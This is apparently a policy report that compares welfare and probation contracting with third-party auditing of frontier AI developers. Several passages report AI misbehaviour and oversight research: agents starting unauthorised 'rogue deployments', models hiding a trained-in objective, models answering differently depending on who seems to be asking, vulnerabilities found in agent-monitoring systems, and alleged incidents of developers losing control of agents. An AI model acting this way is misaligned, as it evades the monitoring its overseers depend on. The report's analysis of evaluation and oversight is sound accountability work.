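Early signs were encouraging. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Report Says ‘Charitable Choice’ Is Making a Difference* (2000) describes a nine-state study sponsored by the Center for Public Justice, which supported the law. From 1996 to the summer of 1999, religious groups in those states made 84 paid agreements with government, worth between $5,000 and more than $350,000, and 41 unpaid ones, such as mentoring welfare recipients. More than half of the 125 involved groups with no previous ties to government. But 125 was a small number for nine states that included California, New York and Texas, and in most cases officials had approached the groups first.

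Religious groups also received little of the money. *Looking for More Players to Expand the Social Safety Net* (Kramer 2013) cites a federal survey of all 50 states that found they got 8 percent of the $1 billion the main welfare programme paid to non-governmental providers in 2001. The Bush administration then tried hard to recruit them, with conferences, technical help and a mailing list that it said had reached 50,000 addresses. Even so, their share of social service grants from nine federal agencies rose only from 11.6 percent in 2002 to 12.8 percent in 2004. At the Department of Labor, however, their share rose from less than 1 percent to 30 percent, so a determined department could find new providers.

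Paperwork kept many groups away from government contracts. Some congregations deliberately keep few records and ask few questions, so people who are wary of officials find them easier to approach. Government contracts require detailed records, which can remove part of what made these congregations useful. Many agencies also paid only when a provider met performance targets, and a small charity with no savings may not survive a late payment. In one programme for high-risk youths, justice agencies doubted that local groups could do the work and held back referrals. The groups needed a steady flow of clients to get paid, so the lack of referrals made them more likely to fail.

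Other groups weren't interested in public money. In five cities, researchers found a few large congregations that ran employment programmes much like those of secular charities, but none had sought government funding.

A demonstration in New York City also tested the claim that congregations know their neighbours. From 2000 to 2003, the city used neighbourhood churches to find welfare clients who had lost benefits, or might lose them, for failing to meet work requirements. The churches had more trouble finding these clients than expected, because the clients moved often and had loose ties to local groups. Kramer reports that the religious groups were better at managing cases than at helping people into work. The smaller churches struggled with performance-based contracts and could not compete for new contracts when the demonstration ended. Local knowledge may still be valuable elsewhere,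 but a purchaser should check that a provider has it.

### The Compassion Capital Fund

The administration also tried to make small charities more capable. Between 2002 and 2009, its Compassion Capital Fund made 1,285 grants. The fund's demonstration programme paid experienced organisations, known as intermediaries, up to $1 million a year for up to three years. The intermediaries trained smaller groups, gave them technical help and passed on some of the money.

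The research firm Abt Associates followed groups that had received this help between 2003 and 2005. At the start, 46 percent had a written strategic plan, and 15 months later 70 percent did. The share that formally measured the results of their services rose from 56 to 69 percent. The evaluation had no comparison group, and more than three-quarters of the groups had already worked with their intermediary and received training from it, so the change can't all be credited to the fund.

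Abt then ran a stronger test with 454 non-profits that had applied to ten intermediaries in 2006, randomly choosing which would get the full help. The others could attend group training but received no individual technical help or money from the programme. After 15 months, the groups with full help had improved more in how they organised themselves, raised money, developed leaders and worked with their communities.

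The improvements were patchy. Abt found significant effects on 22 percent of its measures of organisational development, such as having job descriptions or a dedicated financial manager, and on 12 percent of its measures of programme development. If Abt used the common 5 percent threshold, about 5 percent of measures would show a significant effect by chance, so the result for programmes is not much better than chance. Nearly a fifth of the helped groups won federal money for the first time. But at follow-up they received an average of $9,700 from state and local government, against $33,000 for the control group. Kramer concludes that better management does not easily turn a small charity into a public contractor, and that the gains would probably fade without continued help.

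The evaluations provided even less evidence about clients. The groups that received help did not serve significantly more people than the control group or expand their programmes significantly more. Neither evaluation tested whether clients found work, stopped using drugs or were better off in any other way.

Funders of AI evaluation could repeat this mistake. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, warned in 2025 that tests of AI capabilities were not on track to play the role people expected. Grants can pay for more staff and better tests, but a funder that only counts the staff and tests will not learn whether the evaluator now finds dangers it would have missed before.

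### Smart buyers and hollow states

In *Sharing Power* (1993), the political scientist Donald Kettl argued that a government that contracts out its work must be a "smart buyer" that knows what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought. Choosing well matters most when there are few suppliers and the service is hard to describe, because competition then gives the buyer little protection.

Contracting can erode this knowledge. H. Brinton Milward and Keith Provan, who studied publicly funded mental health services, wrote about the "hollow state", in which government relies on others to deliver its services. Suppose a county closes its own job centres and hires charities to replace them. Its first contract managers are former caseworkers who know how long it takes to help someone and which excuses to doubt. Twenty years later, those managers have retired. Their successors have only ever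 read reports, so they can check that a charity has filed its paperwork but can't judge whether its plan is any good.

The US Coast Guard provides a well-documented case from outside welfare. In 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to plan a new fleet of ships and aircraft and manage the subcontractors who would build it. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, warned in 2004 that the Coast Guard had too few staff to oversee the contractor. One early project lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The longer boats developed structural problems, and the Coast Guard withdrew all eight from service in November 2006. The next year it took back management of the programme, and its commandant admitted it had relied too much on contractors to do the work of government.

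A frontier developer is less likely to end up in this position, because it builds the models itself. The exception is work it buys because it lacks the expertise to do it itself. A developer with no biologists can't easily judge whether a biosecurity firm asked its model the right questions.

Governments are at much greater risk. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise in AI and understand what the administration's voluntary framework requires. That may be true, but a purchaser that relies on companies' expertise can lose the ability to judge their work. Officials who can't judge an audit have to accept the word of the auditor or of the company it audited. This is a good reason for public institutes to keep running some evaluations themselves, even if outside firms could do them more cheaply. Their staff would learn how much effort a proper test takes and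 how to recognise a careless one. The American testing centre's $10 million budget leaves little money for this.

### The supply of AI evaluators

By the end of 2026, many organisations offered to evaluate AI, but few had examined a frontier developer from the inside. Curi notes that some evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models, for example by showing how well the models write code or do mathematics. Testing whether a model might deceive its developer, or whether the developer would notice, takes different skills.

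| Kind of provider | Examples | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profits | METR, SecureBio, Transluce | Deep knowledge of particular dangers | Small staffs |
| Specialist AI safety firms and labs | Apollo Research, Goodfire | New technical methods | A narrow range of expertise |
| Consultancies and assurance firms | Accenture, Booz Allen, Schellman | Many staff and long experience of checking controls | Less of a record with frontier models |
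| Government institutes | The American testing centre and the British AI Security Institute | No need for developers' fees | Dependence on political support, and often on developers' cooperation |

Developers have begun to use a mix of these providers. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choices but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

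METR is on both lists, and earlier in the year it had also assessed internal models at Google and Meta. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. A team that had seen only one company could not have said whether this was true across the industry. But if METR's methods miss a problem, it may go unnoticed at four of the accord's six signatories.

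A company could also use the term "independent evaluation" for very different amounts of work. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It added a few tests of its own over 10 business days. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published in November, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from mid-August to late October.

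### What an inquiry costs

Even a short investigation can be expensive. METR's six-day inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of model credits, or roughly $67,000 a day. At that rate, a two-month inquiry with 40 working days would use about $2.7 million of credits before salaries, and one that ran many experiments on the models could cost far more. For comparison, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in all of 2026.

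METR now has more money than that plan assumed. Its list of updates records about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but donors gave this money for a range of projects, not to provide an inspection service for every developer that needs one.

Skilled people may be harder to find than money. If METR had run its November assessment at all six signatories at once, it would have needed about 15 of its roughly 35 staff full-time. That assessment covered only how fast AI was speeding up research, while the accord covers several kinds of danger. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone, apparently from METR, as saying that METR and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to do all the assessments that companies and governments request.

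A thorough audit might need a much larger team. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. By that standard, the three people METR sent to OpenAI could have covered only a small part of the company. His rule is probably too strict, since an auditor can check one important system without understanding all the others, but it does suggest that a small team shouldn't be asked to judge a whole company.

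The six signatories have promised to hire an auditor by 31 December. They can't all get a large, experienced team in the same month, but the accord does not require one. A company can meet the deadline by signing a small contract or by counting an arrangement it already has, as OpenAI has done. Companies that start late may have to choose between waiting for a specialist and hiring a big firm that has staff available but is still learning about frontier models. A sensible contract would begin with a few systems and leave the rest for later, and the company would disclose which systems the auditor had not yet examined.

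An evaluator also has to keep secrets safe. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR and used $600,000 worth of credits. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, a researcher had left a server exposed to the internet, running an app that AI had helped to write. A flaw in the app disabled its login check without warning, and nobody noticed the theft for weeks. METR didn't have to pay because the developer had given it the credits for free, but a thief who broke into an evaluator with access to an unreleased model could do much more harm. Developers are right to demand good security, though the cost will keep out some small evaluators, much as record-keeping kept out small charities.

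### Accreditation

An accreditation body checks whether a provider has suitable staff, methods and rules before a client hires it. Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, wants the accord's signatories to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors and require them to disclose commercial relationships before work begins. She also wants assessors to use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review.

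Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. If the biggest risks were outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited result for a broad endorsement. She recommends that every report state clearly what the evaluator examined and left out. This is good advice whether or not her firm profits from it, and it takes little effort to follow.

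The case for accreditation is less clear. It can keep out firms with no relevant skills, but it mostly checks what an organisation has. The Compassion Capital Fund showed that a group can easily acquire plans and job descriptions without any evidence that its services improve. Gujarat's auditors also had official certification. Accrediting AI auditors is harder still because, as Krywko reports, no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Cotra argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", partly because companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could prove false.

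Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes addressing this by having a developer state its safety claims and the evaluator try to confirm or refute them. An auditor can test a specific claim such as "Our monitor reads every action by every internal agent within an hour", and an outsider can tell whether the auditor checked it properly, but "We take monitoring seriously" is too vague to test. Accreditors could then examine how well a firm tests specific claims instead of counting its certificates. But a developer that chooses its own claims may leave out the awkward ones, so the evaluator should be free to add some.

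### An overseer of auditors

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. It registers the firms, sets standards, inspects a sample of their work and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors read the auditor's files to see whether the evidence supported the opinion, so they can catch careless work even when the company's accounts are correct.

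In its 2023 inspections, the board's staff found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. The board often picks riskier audits, so the rate across all audits was probably lower. Still, finding so many deficient audits in a profession with settled standards and legal penalties suggests that purchasers should not assume an AI audit is sound just because a respected organisation carried it out.

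A similar board for AI could inspect every audit of a frontier developer, because there would be so few. Hiring inspectors would be difficult, because they would have to know enough about frontier models to notice a missing test, and evaluators and developers would want the same people. The board would also need to see the confidential evidence behind each report. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reported that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. That board could inspect audits if it had expert staff and a right to read auditors' files, but if it had neither, its members would have to rely on what the companies told them.

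Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without lowering quality, and they warn that audits could turn into a box-ticking exercise. Inspection could increase that risk if inspectors look mainly for completed forms. Inspectors would do better to ask an auditor what it would have done if the first test had failed.

### Duplicate evaluations

A purchaser can also have a second team repeat some of the work, as in the Gujarat back-checks. In an open-ended search for faults, the overlap between the two teams' findings gives a rough idea of how many faults both missed. If one team finds n₁ faults, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total number of faults is n₁ × n₂ / m. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

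Suppose two red teams find 20 and 15 faults in a model, and 10 of the faults are the same. The estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about 5 remain. If only 3 faults are the same, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 32, so about 68 remain. A purchaser who counted only the faults found would see 25 in one case and 32 in the other, and would miss the much larger difference in how many are estimated to remain.

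The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find, but neither is quite true. Two teams that both try the best-known attacks will find many of the same faults, so the estimate will be too low. The purchaser should be wary of a large overlap unless the teams used different methods.

Models can also respond differently to different evaluators. In August, researchers at Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but Krywko reports that answers to apparent AI company employees tended to be more cautious. A second team might therefore get a different result because of who it appears to be, even if the first team worked carefully.

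When evaluators are scarce, repeating only a well-chosen part of each audit would leave enough people to carry out the audits themselves. Even a small review can find problems. METR reports that in March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

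### Planted faults

Planting a fault in a model lets a purchaser score auditors against a known answer, which isn't available when they search for real faults. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. That failure may reflect the team's limited access as much as its skill, so a purchaser should give competing providers the same access before comparing their scores.

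Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones are left. If a provider finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones, and the real ones are equally hard to find, there are probably about 15 real faults, 3 of them not yet found. But with only ten planted faults, the provider's true success rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, so one exercise can reveal a very poor provider but can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

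| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A provider without suitable staff, security or rules on conflicts | Poor work by a qualified provider |
| An overseer of auditors | Conclusions that the evidence does not support | A danger that neither the auditor nor the inspector considered |
| Duplicate evaluations | Faults that one team overlooked | Faults that both teams' methods overlook |
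| Planted faults | How often a provider finds known kinds of fault | Real faults that are unlike the planted ones |

A developer that hires a red-teaming firm can plant faults to test it, and has good reason to make the test informative because it wants to know how capable the firm is. It has less reason to set a hard test for its own auditor, and might plant only easy faults to make a lenient auditor look thorough. An overseer could instead design the faults and have a few of the developer's staff insert them in a copy of the model or its monitoring system, without telling the auditor. Those staff would also have to remove the faults afterwards so that none end up in a released model.

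## Who answers when delegated work fails

Finding a fault, whether planted or real, does little good unless somebody fixes it. Accountability therefore requires someone to detect the fault, someone with a duty to act on it, someone who can compel action, and someone who can replace the provider. In welfare contracting, most of these roles fall to the purchaser. In Mississippi, the head of the purchasing agency took part in the fraud and had no wish to act. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice knew that its probation contractors were doing badly, but its contracts gave it little power to make them improve.

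### Mississippi's welfare grants

Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main programme of the 1996 welfare law, gives states a lot of freedom in how they spend federal money. Mississippi's Department of Human Services passed much of its share to two non-profits, the Mississippi Community Education Center and the Family Resource Center. In May 2020 the state auditor, Shad White, reported that $94 million had been spent on questionable purposes or could not be accounted for. That was more than 90 percent of what the state had received over three years, according to The Hill's *Millions in Mississippi welfare funds misused on vehicles, concert tickets, Brett Favre*. PBS's *Welfare misuse scandal highlights wealth divide in Mississippi* reports that the spending included $5 million for a university volleyball arena.

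The misspending was detected late. The Mississippi Office of the State Auditor's *Auditor’s Office Questions Over $90 Million in Spending of Welfare Grants* describes how White's office set out its findings in a yearly audit. An outside accounting firm then had to trace the department's spending back to 2016. Nancy New, who ran the Community Education Center, refused to cooperate, so the firm could not establish what had happened to $40.6 million. It judged only 3 percent of the centre's spending allowable. Our Tupelo's *New audit shows a tragic amount misspent* puts the cost of the firm's audit at $2.1 million. Mississippi had already paid, and a right to inspect a provider's records is most useful while the purchaser still owes it money.

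The department's director, John Davis, was responsible for acting, but he had authorised the spending himself. Investigators arrested him in February 2020, and he later pleaded guilty to charges tied to the scandal. The department could have replaced the two non-profits, but it kept funding them well into the 2020 fiscal year, even after learning that Shad White suspected them of misspending tens of millions of dollars. White's *Auditor says DHS concealed alleged fraud* adds that the department still had no comprehensive way of responding to suspected fraud when auditors reported again in June 2021.

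Forcing repayment was also difficult. White's office demanded that Davis repay more than $77 million in illegal spending plus interest, $96.3 million in total (Mississippi Office of the State Auditor, *Auditor Demands Repayment of Misspent Welfare Money*). Criminal charges covered only about $4 million, because a purchase can break the grant rules without being a crime (Mississippi Today, *The Backchannel*). The department, under a new director, sued more than three dozen people and organisations to recover some of the rest.

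After handing over the money, the state still had to account for the grant to the federal government, which can cut a state's later grants by the amount it misused and make the state replace that money with its own. The state also still had poor families to help.

New leadership did not fix the way the department bought services. In the 2024 fiscal year, non-profits spent nearly $11 million of the same federal grant on childcare. The Mississippi Office of the State Auditor found that the non-profits received the same amount whether a child came every day or one day a month.

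The case is a warning about any arrangement in which purchaser and provider both benefit from ignoring problems, as a developer and a lenient auditor might. More reports from the non-profits to Davis would not have helped. The misspending came to light because White's office answered to neither Davis nor the non-profits.

### Probation in England and Wales

In 2013 the Ministry of Justice began to reform the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community. It replaced 35 public probation trusts with 21 Community Rehabilitation Companies, which supervised low- and medium-risk offenders, and a new National Probation Service, which supervised high-risk offenders. In February 2015, eight mainly private suppliers took over the companies under contracts that paid them partly by results and were due to run until 2021–22.

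Inspectors and auditors were good at detecting the companies' failures. Inspectors found that many offenders had contact with their supervisors only by telephone, so staff missed changes in the risk those offenders posed. The National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019) reported that the companies met an average of 53 percent of their contractual targets. The public service met 94 percent of its targets, although it did different work.

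The ministry also had a clear duty to act, because it remained responsible for protecting the public and carrying out the courts' sentences. But it lacked a way to compel improvement. It had left the contracts vague to encourage innovation, and later concluded that they did not adequately describe five high-risk parts of the service, including contact with offenders and management oversight. If a contract did not require staff to meet offenders in person, the ministry had little basis for penalising a company that only telephoned them.

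Financial penalties were also hard to use. The ministry had tested its plans against a 2 percent fall in the volume of work, but within about two years volumes were between 16 and 48 percent lower than expected. It had assumed that 20 percent of the companies' costs were fixed, but the companies said 77 percent. When they bid, the companies expected a combined profit of £269 million, but by March 2018 they were forecasting a loss of £294 million. When the first reoffending results left them owing £9.3 million, the ministry delayed collecting the money while it negotiated with them. If it had enforced the contracts strictly, some companies might have collapsed, and the ministry would have had to find someone else to supervise their offenders.

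In July 2018 the ministry announced that it would end the contracts in December 2020, 14 months early. Trying to stabilise the companies and then ending the contracts cost at least £467 million more than the original terms required. The total bill was still lower than planned, at up to £2.3 billion instead of £3.7 billion, partly because there was less work to pay for. But taxpayers got a worse service than they had been promised.

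The ministry first planned to hire new contractors, but in May 2019 it decided to move the supervision of all offenders to the public service. MPs called the change "well overdue" in a report quoted in *Early message to new justice secretary* (2019). Probation returned to full public control in June 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025).

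Taking probation back in-house did not solve the problem. In 2024–25 the service met 26 percent of its targets, 24 percentage points fewer than in 2021–22. Russell Webster (2025) notes that the service also found it had underestimated the staff it needed to manage sentences by about a third, or 5,400 people. The Public Accounts Committee later warned that performance had deteriorated since the return to public control (Wired-Gov, *Probation services pushed to the brink of collapse in England and Wales*). Because the targets and the workload have changed, these figures don't show that the contractors were better. But they do show that a purchaser can't count on taking work back in-house as a remedy unless it has enough trained people to do it.

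### What happens to outside findings about AI

Outside evaluators regularly find faults in AI models, but it is often unclear whether anyone acts on them. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors searched the public record for responses. They identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

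Most of these findings did not need a response. Casper and colleagues kept 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent).

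Suppose an evaluator shows that a model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer's response counts if it announces that it has added a filter because of the evaluator's report. It does not count if the developer says only that it takes biosecurity seriously, or if it adds the same filter without telling anyone, even though the public is just as safe with the unannounced filter.

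The 86 percent figure therefore does not measure the share of dangers that developers ignored. A developer may keep a fix quiet so that attackers do not learn about the flaw, or may have found the flaw itself and see no reason to credit anyone else. It may also fix the problem in its next model and describe the change only in general terms. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, often mention outside evaluators only in the abstract. Some findings were also recent, so developers had had little time to respond.

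The result would be reassuring only if silent fixes were very common. Even if developers had silently fixed half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43 percent of all significant findings. The count could also be wrong in the other direction, because a documented fix may not work. The study covers only published findings. A red-teaming firm that reports privately to the developer that hired it may get a quicker response, because the developer asked for the information.

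Casper and colleagues found documented uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action. Apollo Research has warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

The study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal arrangements for companies to respond and for someone to follow up. For example, when the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board cannot force the department to accept its advice, but the public can see which recommendations the department has rejected and why.

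An AI developer could owe its evaluators a similar reply, at least in confidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sending the full report, including confidential material, to both the company and the body that oversees its evaluator. The overseer could then ask what the company had done about each fault and order a new test, without making the fixes public.

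### What the rules require

None of the main rules on frontier AI yet creates that duty. The table shows how they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Outside assessment | Who receives the findings | Reply owed to the evaluator | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, with auditors due by 31 December | Promised | A committee of the company's board | None, but the committee is to ensure that the company fixes problems | None |
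| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Optional | The public, in summary, and the state for some confidential material | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Optional | The public, in summary | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, with full enforcement since August 2026 | Optional under the Act, but promised with exceptions by companies that sign the code | The European AI Office | None, but the company must answer the regulator | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sales |

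The accord comes closest to covering the whole chain, because it names an auditor to detect problems and a committee to make sure the company fixes them. But if the committee does nothing, no outsider can make it act. Mascellino notes that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually include deadlines for answering an auditor.

California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, as DLA Piper (2025) explains. A developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part. However, the law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk adds that only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. If a developer's framework promised to answer every serious outside finding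 within 60 days, the attorney general could enforce that promise, but the developer could avoid this risk by leaving the promise out of its framework.

New York nearly went further by requiring independent audits. The act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 included a yearly audit, with a redacted report for the public and a copy for the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the audit requirement and left a disclosure rule like California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A California policy group had also recommended third-party audits, but neither state's final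 law required them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Illinois is the exception. Cooley (2026) sees its law as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their methods work. But the audit duty does not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so it will not affect the models developers release next year.

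The EU has the strongest sanctions. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies may also sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless their model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness: the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. An evaluator who disagreed with a developer about access would have no definition to point to.

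Governments can also use general laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta had served the company with a subpoena in September. METR's voluntary inquiry in August had covered one week and a list of agreed questions. If the complaint is right, Bonta's power to demand answers revealed a wider problem that METR had no mandate to examine.

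The financial penalty could be small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court that counted violations differently could reach a much higher total, and Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged conduct. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models may be the most useful remedy, but OpenAI may be testing very different models by the time a court issues one.

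### Suing the auditor

The risk of being sued could also give an auditor a reason to be careful. The law on AI auditors is unsettled, so the best guides are cases about accountants and product inspectors. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for a careless audit of another company, because the firm had no contract with the lender and might otherwise owe money to an unlimited number of strangers. Many American states now allow claims from a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on its report. Under that approach, a bank that bought an AI system after receiving the auditor's report might have a claim, but a hospital that the system later hacked might not.

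Courts can be more willing to hold inspectors liable when people suffer physical injury. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with industrial silicone, while TÜV Rheinland, an inspection firm it paid, certified its quality controls. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such an inspector had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the product, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV negligent. Unless a law on AI audits specifies what auditors must check, courts will have to decide that after someone has been hurt.

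Unlimited liability gives auditors no extra reason to be careful once a claim exceeds what they can pay. An auditor with $10 million in assets and no insurance would lose as much to a $10 million claim as to a $1 billion one. A non-profit might decide that the work was not worth the risk and leave it to larger firms with better lawyers and less expertise. The auditors that stayed would have good reason to qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could rely on them.

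Another question is whether a clean report should protect the developer. Under ordinary negligence law, hiring a competent auditor helps show that a company took care, but it is not conclusive. A statute could make a clean report a complete defence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people, and a complete defence could easily have that effect.

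Each rule also affects what auditors and developers are willing to put in writing.

| Rule | Likely effect on the auditor | Likely effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can sue the auditor for negligence | It can write frankly, but careless work costs it less | It has less assurance that the audit was thorough |
| Anyone harmed can sue the auditor for negligence | It searches harder, but hedges its findings or leaves the market | It gets vaguer reports |
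| A clean report protects the developer from lawsuits | It faces more demand for lenient reports | It withholds awkward evidence and narrows the audit |
| Courts can use an adverse report against the developer | It faces pressure to soften its wording | It avoids questions that might produce a bad answer |
| The developer gets protection only if it discloses a fault and fixes it promptly | It can describe the fault plainly | It gains from finding faults early |

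The last rule creates the best incentives, though it needs someone to confirm that the fix works. It would not excuse a developer that knowingly released a model with a serious fault, hoping to repair it later. American law handles the problem differently for crash investigations, by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Investigators can say what caused a crash without deciding who pays, and the people suing can still use the underlying facts.

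A sensible compromise would make auditors liable for knowingly false statements and gross carelessness, require them to carry insurance, and cap their liability at an amount a small evaluator could afford to insure. The FRONTIER Act's proposed shield would give licensed verifiers more protection than this. It makes sense only if officials check the verifiers' work often, because injured people could no longer hold verifiers to account by suing them.

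Evaluators who test models without the developer's permission also risk having the developer close their accounts or threaten to sue them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an earlier proposal for legal and technical safe harbours that would protect people who test in good faith. Such protection is easier to justify than immunity for negligence, because it protects the search for faults while leaving auditors responsible for what they tell the people who rely on them.

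### Replacing a provider without a gap

A purchaser with good grounds to dismiss a provider may still keep it because nobody else is ready to take over. One replacement during the probation reforms went fairly smoothly. In October 2018 the owner of Working Links, which ran three of the rehabilitation companies, told the ministry that it was worried about their finances. The ministry compared setting up a government company with transferring the work to another contractor. Working Links and its three companies went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 14 February 2019. The next day, the ministry transferred their staff and services in Wales and the south-west of England to a company that already ran probation in Kent, Surrey and Sussex.

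The ministry could do this because it had about four months' warning and another contractor already doing the same work. Its rule that no parent company could control more than a quarter of the market also helped keep alternatives available. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the Justice Committee’s Ninth Report of Session 2017-19*, ministers accepted a recommendation to keep watching the remaining companies' finances and to prepare for further failures. They also had reason to worry about the quality of the work. The National Audit Office reported that the ministry expected companies to take "drastic" steps to limit their losses before the contracts ended, and that some had begun to submit plans for withdrawing services.

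An AI auditor can fail even when it is financially sound. It might miss an obvious danger, leak a secret or turn out to have an undisclosed interest in the developer. A replacement would need security checks, access to the models and time to learn the systems. If that takes three months and the old auditor leaves after one, nobody will be checking the developer for two months. The simplest protection is to have a second evaluator in place already, which is another reason to follow the AI Evaluator Forum's advice to embed several.

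The outgoing auditor should also hand over its methods, its unresolved findings and a list of the systems it never examined. Its secret tests should go to the new auditor or to an overseer, since a developer that received them could train its next model to pass. For continuous monitoring, the old and new monitors should run at the same time for a while. The purchaser can then plant test incidents and switch off the old monitor only when the new one catches them reliably.

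A developer could also replace an auditor for being too thorough. American financial regulation has a safeguard against this. When a listed company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements with the auditor. It must also ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would let a developer change auditors but make it harder to hide the reason. A stricter version would require a regulator's consent and keep the old auditor in place until the new one had started.

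Someone also has to decide what to do about the failed auditor's earlier reports. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, many listed companies needed a new auditor, and the American securities regulator temporarily let some of them file unaudited accounts. An AI regulator could allow a similar grace period for models already in use, as long as the developer kept monitoring them and a new auditor rechecked the most serious risks first. During that period, the developer could wait to release a more powerful model until the new auditor had examined it.
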